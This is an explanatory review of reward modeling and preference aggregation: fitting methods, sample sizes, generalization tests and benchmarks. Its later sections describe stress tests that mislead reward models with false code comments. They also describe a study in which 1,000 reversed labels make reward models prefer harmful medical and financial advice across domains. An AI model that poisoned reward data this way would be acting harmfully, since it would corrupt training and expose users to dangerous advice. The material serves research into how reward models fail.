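In a hypothetical population, 60 percent of people value detail and caution equally. The other 40 percent dislike both, with weights of −0.72 on detail and −0.69 on caution. Everyone would give up 1 point of detail for 1.02 points of caution. If all comparisons have length 1, the fitted weights are proportional to (0.137, 0.146), so the trade also raises the fitted reward.

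Now suppose that comparisons that differ only in caution are twice as long as those that differ only in detail, with the lengths in between tracing an ellipse. The best Bradley-Terry weights become about 0.28 for detail and 0.24 for caution, so the trade lowers the reward. People are divided about both features, so the model should predict only a modest majority on either. A two-point change needs a smaller weight per point than a one-point change to produce that majority, so caution gets too little weight.

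A simple repair is to divide each difference in features by its length before computing the loss, which leaves every linear respondent's preferences unchanged. The theorem also holds when the lengths vary within a fixed limit, if their distribution is the same in every direction and for every respondent.

An uneven spread of directions is harder to correct. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest running principal component analysis on the normalized differences to find the directions along which they vary most. If some directions dominate, the developer can give the rarer ones more weight or, at worst, collect more comparisons.

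Hollender and Kraiczy do not measure how close any real data set comes to the ideal, but ordinary data are plainly far from it. In the ibuprofen example, the three comparisons all lie within 45 degrees of one another and have lengths of 1, 1.4 and 2.2. The Habermas Machine statements that Nasipuri and colleagues used supply at most 1,500 independent differences for 768 features. Even if those 1,500 had pointed in random directions, a typical new comparison would be about 83 degrees from the nearest of them, almost a right angle. An average over random directions can become stable long before the directions cover the space, but Hollender and Kraiczy do not establish how many comparisons a stable average requires.

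A developer also can't simply request a pair of replies whose difference points in a chosen direction, because language models write the replies and the differences cluster around whatever the models tend to vary. Whether directions are evenly spread also depends on the units. If caution were scored out of 10 instead of 5, directions that had been evenly spread would lean towards caution. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding has any meaningful standard of evenness, but don't answer the question.

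### Paraphrases that change other scores

In the earlier example with five respondents, adding paraphrases widened B's Borda lead over A. Paraphrases can also reverse the order of two options. Suppose ten people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Three people rank them romance, art, food; three rank them romance, food, art; and four rank them art, food, romance. If paraphrases of the food description are then added, and everyone ranks them next to the original, six people prefer romance to each new paraphrase and seven prefer art.

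| Paraphrases of food added | Borda points for romance | Borda points for art |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | 25 |

Adding two paraphrases puts art ahead of romance, even though the wording of both options and everyone's opinions of them are unchanged. Six of the ten respondents still prefer romance to art. A Bradley-Terry fit with free scores ranks the options in the same order as Borda, so it also puts art ahead.

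Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the property that this example violates. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if adding a reply close enough to an existing one gives the two replies nearly equal scores and barely changes any other score. Formally, for any tolerated change δ there must be a distance ε within which this holds. The definition assumes that the observed vote shares match the population's, because extra answers may legitimately change a fit based on a small sample. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, is not robust.

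Their remedy gives each reply a weight w equal to the fraction of the space of possible replies that lies nearer to it than to any other reply in the data. The method then minimizes

sum over pairs of w(x) × w(y) × (share preferring x to y) × log(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) + (λ/2) × sum of w(x) × r(x)²

where the first sum counts each pair in both orders. If romance, art and food each occupy a third of the space, the three versions of the food description share one third between them. Romance then has a weighted win rate of (0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.40 against the other topics and art has (0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.37, however many paraphrases of food there are. The fitted scores follow this weighted order.

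Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with replies at three corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third reply, at (0.9, 1), changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Almost all of the third reply's weight moves to the copy, but their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the third reply had alone. The weighting is therefore robust to near-copies if similar replies also get similar votes, because the copy then contributes to the loss roughly what the third reply used to.

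One can read the weighted loss as an estimate of what the ordinary loss would be if people had compared every possible reply, with the nearest collected reply standing in for each missing one. This makes it directly relevant to unseen options, but the quality of the estimate depends on how distance is measured. If the distance ignores whether a reply warns about asthma, the method treats two replies that differ only in that warning as near-copies and gives less weight to comparisons involving them. The weights also depend on the boundaries of the space. Doubling the square's width, with the same three replies, changes their weights to 0.19, 0.38 and 0.44.

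Giving equal weight to equal-sized regions of the space is debatable. A model may write one kind of answer thousands of times because users often need it, and a strange answer can get a large weight just because no other answers are near it. Balancing the replies also leaves the directions and lengths of the comparisons uneven, so it isn't enough to meet the conditions of Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem.

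The experimental evidence comes from a single case. Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained neural networks on two data sets, one with added near-copies. Under the standard loss, romance had the highest average score without the copies and art had the highest with them. Under the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. This confirms that the problem can occur in text as well as in theory, but the researchers built the clusters deliberately and draw no conclusion about how common they are.

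Their theory also assumes many judgments of every pair, but in preference data each reply often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar replies and treating each group as one option, which again requires choosing how to measure the distance between replies.

### How many answers each person should give

What a data set with one anonymous answer per person can reveal depends on what one assumes about people.

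*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that everyone's weights have length 1 and that the developer can produce a pair of replies that differ in any chosen direction. Each person gets one question about a randomly chosen direction. If the person approves of the change, the developer records it as an arrow of length 1, and otherwise records zero. The symmetry argument used above for evenly spread comparisons shows that these records average out to

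c × (average of everyone's weights)

where c is a known constant, 1/π for two features and roughly proportional to 1/√d for d features. Dividing by c gives the average weights, and these are enough to find the reply with the highest average worth. To get within ε of the average weights, except with probability δ, the number of people needed grows in proportion to (d/ε²) × log(1/δ). For 768 features, an error of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, that is 230,000 people, times a constant that the paper leaves unspecified.

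This result assumes that everyone's weights have length 1, so by definition nobody cares more than anyone else, and only the directions remain to be learned. The method would therefore treat the Pell Grant applicants' need for information as no stronger than other customers' mild wish to avoid it. Without that assumption, pooled comparisons can't always recover the order of average welfare, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. Procaccia and colleagues show that even with just two respondents and two options, any method's scores can be arbitrarily far from the true average.

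Collecting only one answer from each person also hides how divided people are. Suppose half of a population prefers cautious replies by a Bradley-Terry lead of 3 and half prefers incautious ones by the same lead. Each person picks their preferred kind of reply 95 percent of the time, but the two halves cancel, so every comparison splits evenly. A population that doesn't care about caution also splits evenly, so adding respondents wouldn't tell the two populations apart. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use this kind of symmetry in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that single comparisons cannot identify the distribution of people's weights.

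Asking each person two such questions distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one. A person's two answers favor the same side with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 91 percent of the time, in the divided population, but only half the time in the indifferent one. The developer only has to record that both answers came from the same person.

For the linear model, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* turns this into an estimate of the average product of every two weights. It again uses random directions, and keeps only cases where a person approves of both changes. Suppose everyone has weight 0 on detail, while half the people have weight 1 on caution and half have −1. Both average weights are zero, but the average squared weight is 1 for caution and 0 for detail. If people were split over detail instead, the average squared weight would be 0 for caution and 1 for detail.

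The products matter for anyone who wants to avoid divisive replies. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. A developer who subtracts half a standard deviation from the average would score them 2 and 1.5, but computing the second score requires knowing how people's valuations vary.

Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. Reversing the signs of a person's weights reverses all their answers and any odd product of the weights, such as a weight cubed. Single answers, collected over all directions, determine the averages of these odd products. Even products, such as a weight squared, stay the same when the signs are reversed, so single answers can't determine their averages. But every even product is the product of two odd ones, so pairs of answers from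 the same person determine its average. Together, the odd and even averages determine the distribution.

The result assumes unlimited respondents, drawn at random from the population, whose preferences are linear in the known features. It extends to noisy answers. With finite data, though, estimating the finer details of the distribution takes a very large number of respondents. With ten features, the paper's bound on the number of respondents needed to estimate averages of products of three weights is about ten million times larger when each respondent gives two answers than when each gives three. Both bounds are upper limits with unspecified constants, so the true gap may be smaller, but a developer who wants more than averages and variances should plan to ask each respondent more than two questions.

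Chidambaram and colleagues infer the distribution of preferences from one answer per person by showing three replies instead of two. For example, half the people might score replies with low, medium and high caution −3, 0 and 3, while the other half score them 3, 0 and −3. Choices between any two replies would split evenly. But when people choose the best of all three, 48 percent choose each extreme and 5 percent choose the middle, whereas an indifferent population would choose each reply a third of the time.

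Their theorem, which they take from earlier work in econometrics, has four conditions:

- people choose by a version of the Bradley-Terry model for several options, with linear scores;
- the distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails;
- the features of each reply vary freely in every direction around zero;
- the replies a person sees are unrelated to that person's weights.

The last condition fails if, for example, people write their own prompts and so mostly judge answers on topics they care about.

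In practice, offering three options instead of two helped only a little. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. Their method sorts users into probable types and trains a language model for each type. Moving from pairs to three options raised accuracy from 52 and 55 percent to 58 percent for the two opposed types, but lowered it from 65 to 63 percent for the third. Models trained on plentiful data with known types reached 71 to 77 percent. Three-way choices made the types identifiable in principle, but one answer per user still gave the method very little to learn from.

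Other signals can help where a second question is impractical. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that one graded answer per person, such as whether a preference is strong, also identifies the distribution for almost any threshold of strength, though the paper doesn't give the sample size needed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to answer. On synthetic data and on a data set of choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, adding response times removed a bias that remained with choices alone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the possibility that some disagreement comes from people who see no real difference but have to pick one. An "about equal" button would let them say so.

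Asking every type of user about every pair costs more, and its benefit depends on the training method. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies DPO and similar methods. It proves that when there are more than three types of user and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, any loss that reliably leads to the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can use those pairs by fitting a separate reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the data with the average.

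### Sampling people and questions together

Even a perfect description of the respondents may not fit the people the model will serve or the questions they will ask. Qiu's representative social choice addresses both problems by drawing person-question pairs at random, with more important questions drawn more often. Juries and legislatures face the same problems, since a few people decide a few cases on behalf of many.

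For yes-or-no questions, the full version of Qiu's bound on the number n of data points is

n ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

V is again the VC dimension, which for linear rewards equals the number of features. ε is the largest acceptable gap between sample and population agreement, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger gap, and c is an unspecified constant.

The bound holds for every aggregate in the family at once. It has to, because a developer picks the aggregate that agrees best with the sample, and that aggregate's agreement with the sample probably overstates its agreement with the population. If the two differ by at most ε for every aggregate, the chosen aggregate's population agreement is within 2ε of the best available, since sample agreement can be ε too high for the chosen aggregate and ε too low for the best one.

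A shortlist makes it possible to calculate a sample size without the unknown constant. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate rewards and wants every gap to be at most 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives

n = log(2 × 1,000/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 10.6/0.005 ≈ 2,120

So 2,120 answers are enough to choose a reward within 10 points of the best on the list. For all linear rewards on detail and caution, Qiu's formula gives about 5,300 times c answers, and for 768 features it gives about 3.9 million times c. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer answers may be enough for ordinary data.

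The calculation assumes that each answer comes from a newly drawn person and question. Several answers from one person are less informative about the population than the same number from different people, because they share that person's views. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.05, then 2,120 answers from 1,060 people are equivalent to about 2,020 independent ones, but the same number from 21 people, at about 100 each, are equivalent to only about 360. Asking each person a second question therefore reduces representativeness only slightly and reveals much about disagreement, while asking far fewer people many more questions reduces representativeness a great deal.

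Without shared features, every prompt needs its own data. For a scoring rule such as Borda count, applied separately to each of |I| prompts with N possible replies, Qiu's bound grows with |I| × N × log N. With 1,000 prompts, four replies each and the same ε and δ, the bound is about 2.2 million answers times a constant. Those answers would not help with a prompt outside the thousand.

Some conflicts remain however large the sample is. Qiu proves a counterpart of Arrow's impossibility theorem for aggregates based on samples. When questions have at least three possible replies and any combination of rankings is allowed, no method can satisfy a convergence condition and probabilistic versions of both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. A second theorem covers restricted families of rankings, such as those a language model can actually produce. The conflict then arises when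 at least one question has a structure Qiu calls cyclically privileged. Every question has this structure in Arrow's original setting. Reward models already violate independence by scoring unseen replies such as D.

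## Testing the model on options outside its training data

A developer can estimate how well a reward model will rank new options by setting aside some of the respondents' comparisons, fitting the model to the rest, and counting how many of the reserved comparisons it predicts correctly. If the developer sets comparisons aside at random, the same options may appear in both sets, and the test then measures only how well the model predicts missing comparisons between options it was trained on. To test the model on new options, the developer has to choose some options and set aside every comparison that includes them. New prompts, topics and respondents each need a separate test of the same kind.

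### What to hold out

Suppose a developer fits two models to the nine answers from Ana, Ben and Chloe. One is the linear reward on detail and caution. The other, a free-score model, fits a separate score to each reply, with a small penalty on large scores. Both rank the replies A, B, C, so they predict the same answers to any further questions about those three. But the linear reward ranks D first, while the free-score model leaves it at zero, below A, level with B and above C.

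The table shows how each model would do on five tests, given the weights assumed earlier for the three people and counting a tie as half right. In the medicine and tenancy tests, the new replies have the same detail and caution as A, B, C and D. The three people keep their weights for the medicine question, but all share Ana's weights for the tenancy question.

| What the developer holds out | Free scores | Linear reward |
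|---|---|---|
| Further answers about A, B and C | 78% | 78% |
| All answers about reply D | 61% | 89% |
| Another question about medicines | 50% | 83% |
| The topic of tenancy law | 50% | 67% |
| New respondents like Ana, comparing A, B and C | 67% | 67% |

The first test does not distinguish between the models, although one of them is useless for any new prompt. The linear reward generalizes to D and to another medicine question, but does worse on tenancy law because people want something different there. To fix that, the developer would need comparisons about tenancy law or a model whose weights can change with the topic. Better features for describing replies would not help. For the last row, the developer would need a broader sample of people.

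If each reply appears in only one comparison, a random split of the comparisons already keeps the test replies out of the training data, though the same prompts and respondents may still appear in both sets. The test set may also contain paraphrases of training replies, which are hardly new options, so developers can group similar replies before splitting and hold out whole groups. They should use the same kind of split to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights, because the settings that work best on familiar options may not work best on new ones.

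A large number of answers can make a test look more precise than it is. A thousand answers about tenancy law provide a lot of evidence about how well the model predicts preferences on tenancy law, but they sample only one new topic.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

No single ranking could score above 78 percent in the first row, because only seven of the nine answers agree with the majority on their pair. The highest possible accuracy on individual answers is the average share of answers that agree with the majority. Estimating this share requires several people's answers to the same comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists public data sets with such answers, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

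*TASTE* (2026) calculates such a ceiling for designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, with five raters per pair. It divides the larger number of votes by five and averages the results over all pairs, which gives 0.741. The paper describes this as one rater's accuracy in predicting the majority of the other four, but the formula also counts the rater's own vote. For a three-to-two split, the formula gives 0.6, but a rater would match the majority of the other four only 30 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a match.

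Small panels also make people seem to agree more than they do. A five-person panel always has at least three votes on one side, so the formula would give about 0.69 even if the population were evenly split on every pair. An estimate of 0.741 is therefore compatible with a great deal of disagreement.

The ceiling also depends on whether the model is predicting individual answers or majorities. If 60 percent of people prefer one reply, a model that always picks it will match 60 percent of individual answers but 68 percent of five-person majorities. For predicting majorities, *TASTE* proposes a second ceiling, which assumes perfect accuracy on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and 50 percent accuracy on 3–2 votes. On its data, the paper treats any accuracy above 78 percent as a sign that test answers probably leaked into training or the labels are wrong. It also recommends reporting accuracy separately for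 each size of majority, which distinguishes serious errors on unanimous pairs from errors that may be unavoidable because people disagree.

### Moving to another data set

A harder test is to evaluate the model on a preference data set that someone else collected. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three data sets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They trained reward models on one data set and tested them on others of the same type. The paper is mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels further comparisons for a larger model. This setup imitates people supervising future AI systems more capable than themselves.

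The table gives the accuracy of Llama models on the three helpfulness data sets. The models in the first three rows were trained on HelpSteer3. The last row uses a separate model for each test data set, trained on that data set's original labels.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, original labels | 74.0 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
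| Large model, original labels | 79.3 | 73.5 | 61.0 |
| Large model, original labels of the test data set | 79.3 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

The large model outperforms its small teacher on HelpSteer3, but its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful is little better than chance. The gain on HelpSteer3 is uncertain because, with 915 test comparisons, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 21-point drop on Anthropic Helpful is far larger than that margin.

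Weak supervision explains little of this failure, which also affects ordinary reward models. Over all 24 transfers between data sets, large models that learned from a small model's labels fell 6.37 points short of models trained on the test data set's own labels. When the large models learned from the original labels of their training data set instead, they still fell 5.22 points short.

Transfer can work much better in one direction than in the other. A large Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful, with labels from a small model, scored 72.6 percent on that data set and 68.9 percent on HelpSteer3. It was trained on 57,698 comparisons, while the model trained on HelpSteer3 had only 8,854, which may partly explain the difference. High accuracy can also reflect an easy test. A model trained on RAIL, one of the harmlessness data sets, scored 95.7 percent on another, PKU-SafeRLHF, while a model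 trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels scored only 89.3 percent.

Le and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations of replies close to those it had before training on preferences. With this penalty, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 improved from 54.4 to 61.2 percent on Anthropic Helpful, and the average shortfall fell from 6.37 to 5.45 points. However, the result for the same transfer with Qwen models fell from 59.4 to 56.8 percent.

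It is unclear how much of the shortfall is a failure to generalize. People chose between replies for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings for UltraFeedback. If these judges had different standards, a reward that fit one set of preferences perfectly would still make mistakes on another. The data sets also differ in their prompts and styles of reply. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot separate these causes. Separating them would require the same people to judge options from both the training and test data sets.

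### Rewording the replies

Some tests need no new answers from respondents. If rewording two replies leaves their meaning unchanged, respondents should rank them as before, so a reward model that changes its ranking has probably made a mistake.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a widely used collection of prompts, each with one better and one worse reply. Some changes imitate everyday variation, such as paraphrases, typos, and translation into Spanish and back. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program and "good" to every line of the worse one.

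When researchers changed a benchmark's text in 28 ways, ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, in some cases falling below 50 percent. One change exposed a flaw in the benchmark, which put every correct answer to its mathematics problems in a box and every wrong answer under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95 percent to 73 percent. Holding out some of the problems at random would not have revealed this flaw, because the held-out problems would have had the same pattern. Among the seven models that give each reply a score, the most accurate one on the original text lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

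To make reward models more stable, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each reply in a training set of rated replies and penalized the model for scoring a reply and its paraphrase differently, much as the diffusion prior penalizes different scores for similar options. On a set of difficult chat questions, the average loss of accuracy from rewording fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. The improvement also held for changes other than paraphrases. But accuracy on the original wording fell from 70.6 to 66.4 percent, while accuracy on the altered wording rose from 54.1 to 57.7 percent. Developers need to check accuracy as well as stability, because a model that gave every reply the same score would be perfectly stable.

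These results do not directly measure agreement with respondents. The correct rankings come from RewardBench, whose creators checked the labels by hand, and nobody asked people to rank the altered replies. People would probably ignore a few typos, but false comments in a program might mislead them too.

### Why a separate scoring head copes better with new wording

Part of this sensitivity to wording can come from how the model calculates its scores. An explicit reward model converts a prompt x and a reply y into a list of numbers h(x, y), its hidden representation, and then takes a weighted sum:

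r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

The weights u form a separate scoring head. An implicit reward model, such as the one that DPO produces, has no scoring head. Its score comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to replies:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

Here π is the probability after training, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. Their explanation for the difference is easiest to follow when every reply is a single token (a word or part of a word) and the hidden representations stay fixed.

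A language model has a separate set of weights U for each token, and makes a token's probability proportional to exp(U·h(x)). When we subtract the log probabilities of two replies, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 cancels out. The part of the score difference that training can change is then

β × (U of preferred token − U of rejected token)·h(x)

so each comparison changes the weights of only those two tokens. Tokens that never appear in the training replies keep their original weights. The implicit reward ties any two of them and is right half the time, however much data it has. It is in the same position as the free-score model was with D.

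In an explicit reward model, all replies share the weights u. A training step changes the score of a new reply in proportion to

h(new reply)·(h(preferred reply) − h(rejected reply))

The new reply's score rises if its representation is more like that of the preferred reply, even if the two replies share no words. This works as long as the representations capture meaning.

For longer replies, the implicit reward can be less accurate than random guessing. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of other words that could take its place, so a reply with the same meaning in different words may lose reward.

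Razin and colleagues trained reward models on prompts asking whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree, and treated agreement as preferred. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time.

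The difference was smaller on ordinary data. The next table shows average accuracy for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters after training on UltraFeedback.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same comparisons, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The first two rows measure agreement with GPT-4's ratings, not people's. Explicit models scored higher in both rows but about 10 points lower on mathematics and programming. The mechanism does not explain why implicit models would do better on a new subject, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. A developer choosing between explicit and implicit models therefore needs to know whether the new options will differ from the training data mostly in wording or in subject.

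One experiment also rules out a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models, that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, but could not produce a single correct route.

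### Preferences that depend on the request

A reward model also has to change its ranking when the user wants something different. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four replies. Language models wrote the replies to differ clearly in how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured they were. For each reply, a language model then wrote a request that that reply fits better than the other three do. In one set about armed robbery, a short formal reply goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long casual reply goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

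A reward that didn't depend on the request would rank the four replies the same way every time. It would therefore rank the right reply first for exactly one request in four and order exactly half the pairs correctly. These are the baselines for the results.

The best of 24 model configurations, Qwen3-235B, picked the right reply for 49.27 percent of the requests. Zhou and Li prompted this large general-purpose language model to rank all four replies at once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with a scoring head, picked the right reply for 49.16 percent and had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97 percent. Choosing the best of four is harder than choosing between two because the right reply must win three comparisons. If errors in those comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70 percent would lead to the right choice only 34 percent of the time. The actual rate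 was 49 percent, so the errors tend to occur together.

The two models differed much more in stability. Zhou and Li also worded each request in two other ways. The small model ranked all four replies identically under all three wordings 58 percent of the time, and the large one only 16 percent. In line with the findings on scoring heads, an explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family had a pairwise accuracy of 62.7 percent, against 55.4 percent for an implicit one built on the same base model.

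No respondents took part in *RMGAP*. Language models wrote the requests and replies and did most of the quality control, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the data. The test therefore measures whether a reward model follows stated wishes about style. It does not reproduce the disagreement between Ana and Ben, who want different answers to the same question. Since each request is meant to have one correct reply, disagreement among respondents cannot explain the low scores, though some requests may be ambiguous.

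### Correct answers on new prompts

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users, and checked that the prompts did not overlap with 20 common tests of language models. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Other prompts have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. For these, the model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores.

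Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the published results, at 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 percent at spotting off-topic replies but only 66.3 percent at checking whether replies followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Leading models generally scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Among general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 percent and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5 percent. The general-purpose models in the table all date from 2025, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

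*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts and does not rely on people's votes to decide which replies are correct. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a reply was accurate. Programs checked whether replies followed precise instructions, and the researchers verified the mathematics by hand. Malik and colleagues chose such labels partly because preferences are subjective. A high score shows that a reward model can identify correct replies to new questions, but the model could still wrongly predict how Ana, Ben and Chloe weigh detail against caution.

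### Whether test scores predict the trained model

Developers use these tests because it is expensive to train a language model with each candidate reward model and ask people to compare the results. Frick, Li and colleagues did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They used each one to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B by DPO and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between replies from anonymous models. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama, although the differences were within the margin of error.

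The researchers then looked for a cheaper test that would have predicted these results. Accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors predicted them best, ahead of accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Its reported correlation with the final scores was 0.77. With only nine models, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final scores. A reward model's results on its weaker kinds of prompt also tended to predict the outcome better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model.

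This is the clearest evidence that agreement with respondents matters, since people supplied both the test answers and the final verdicts. Studies without human verdicts have mixed results, partly because they use the reward in different ways. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 replies to questions from seven standard tests. The quality of the chosen replies correlated at 0.87 with the models' *RewardBench 2* scores.

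The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Very low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Mismatches between the reward model and the training setup mattered more than the score. Results dropped sharply, even with a high benchmark score, when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model in training or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

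*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also found that the choice of prompts matters. A reward model's accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated negatively with improvement in the trained language model, while its accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted that improvement much better. These experiments used another reward model in place of the true preferences, so they do not show which language model people would have preferred.

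A correlation can also be weak because the candidates are too alike. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models that write out their reasoning all scored between about 73 and 76 percent on HelpSteer3, and this accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the language models trained with them. A stricter score that also required sound reasoning correlated at 0.95. Two reward models may pick the same reply for different reasons, and those reasons affect how they rank other replies.

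Even a reliable average covers only the replies in the test. Training changes the language model's replies and favours those with the highest scores, where errors may be far more common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed a language model towards longer replies, while one with 72 billion kept reply length much more stable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared versions of one reward model saved at different points in its training and found that the most accurate version on a fixed test was not the best for training a language model. A more relevant test would use the replies the language model writes during training, to the prompts it will receive, and repeat the measurement as those replies change.

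## When the learned aggregate reverses respondents' views

A reward model with no relevant information about a set of new pairs ranks about half of them correctly. A model that ranks only 10 percent correctly does have relevant information, because reversing all its rankings would make it right 90 percent of the time, but it has learned the opposite of what people prefer. Training a language model on such a reward steadily favours the replies that people like less, whereas training on random rankings achieves little.

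A test needs enough pairs to distinguish a model that reverses respondents' views from one that is guessing. On 100 pairs, guessing gives between 40 and 60 percent correct in about 95 percent of tests, so a result of 45 percent could be luck, but 30 percent almost certainly isn't. A model can also reverse respondents' views on one topic and still score near 50 percent overall. For example, a model that ranks every pair about medicines correctly and every pair about tenancy law backwards scores 50 percent on a test split evenly between the two topics, so developers need to check accuracy on each topic separately.

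The 54 percent accuracy on Anthropic Helpful in the earlier transfer tests appears to result from missing information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, deliberately produced a similar result. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people judged replies to mostly ordinary requests by helpfulness and replies to mostly provocative requests by harmlessness. Their models received the judge's aim as an input. They then tested the models on cases that mixed these pairings, such as predicting which reply to a provocative request someone judging helpfulness would prefer. When the training data paired each aim with only one kind of request, accuracy on the mixed cases fell to just below 55 percent. It rose again when the training data included some mixed cases.

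A second experiment used preferences computed from two ratings, one for truthfulness and one for following instructions. When the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8 percent on new pairs of the same kind and 59.7 percent on pairs where the correlation was negative. Raising the training correlation to 0.9 lowered accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs to 57.8 percent. The models separated the two qualities poorly, but their accuracy stayed above chance.

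### How far 1,000 reversed labels spread

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tests whether it also happens in reward models, using two strong ones, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, both trained on 26 million preference pairs.

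Puri and Prakash had a language model write questions in eight domains of everyday advice, each with one sound and one harmful answer. In one medical example, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. The sound answer is to have a doctor see the child that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital. They trained each reward model on 1,000 answer pairs from either the medical or the financial domain, with the harmful answer labelled as preferred. A different language model wrote the 799 new test pairs, which covered all eight domains, so the results are less likely to reflect only one writer's style.

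As a control, they trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled preferred. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test domain | Before training | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0 | 9 | 86 | 98 |
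| Financial | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home safety | 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Medical | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| Sports | 0 | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Technical security | 0 | 6 | 86 | 98 |

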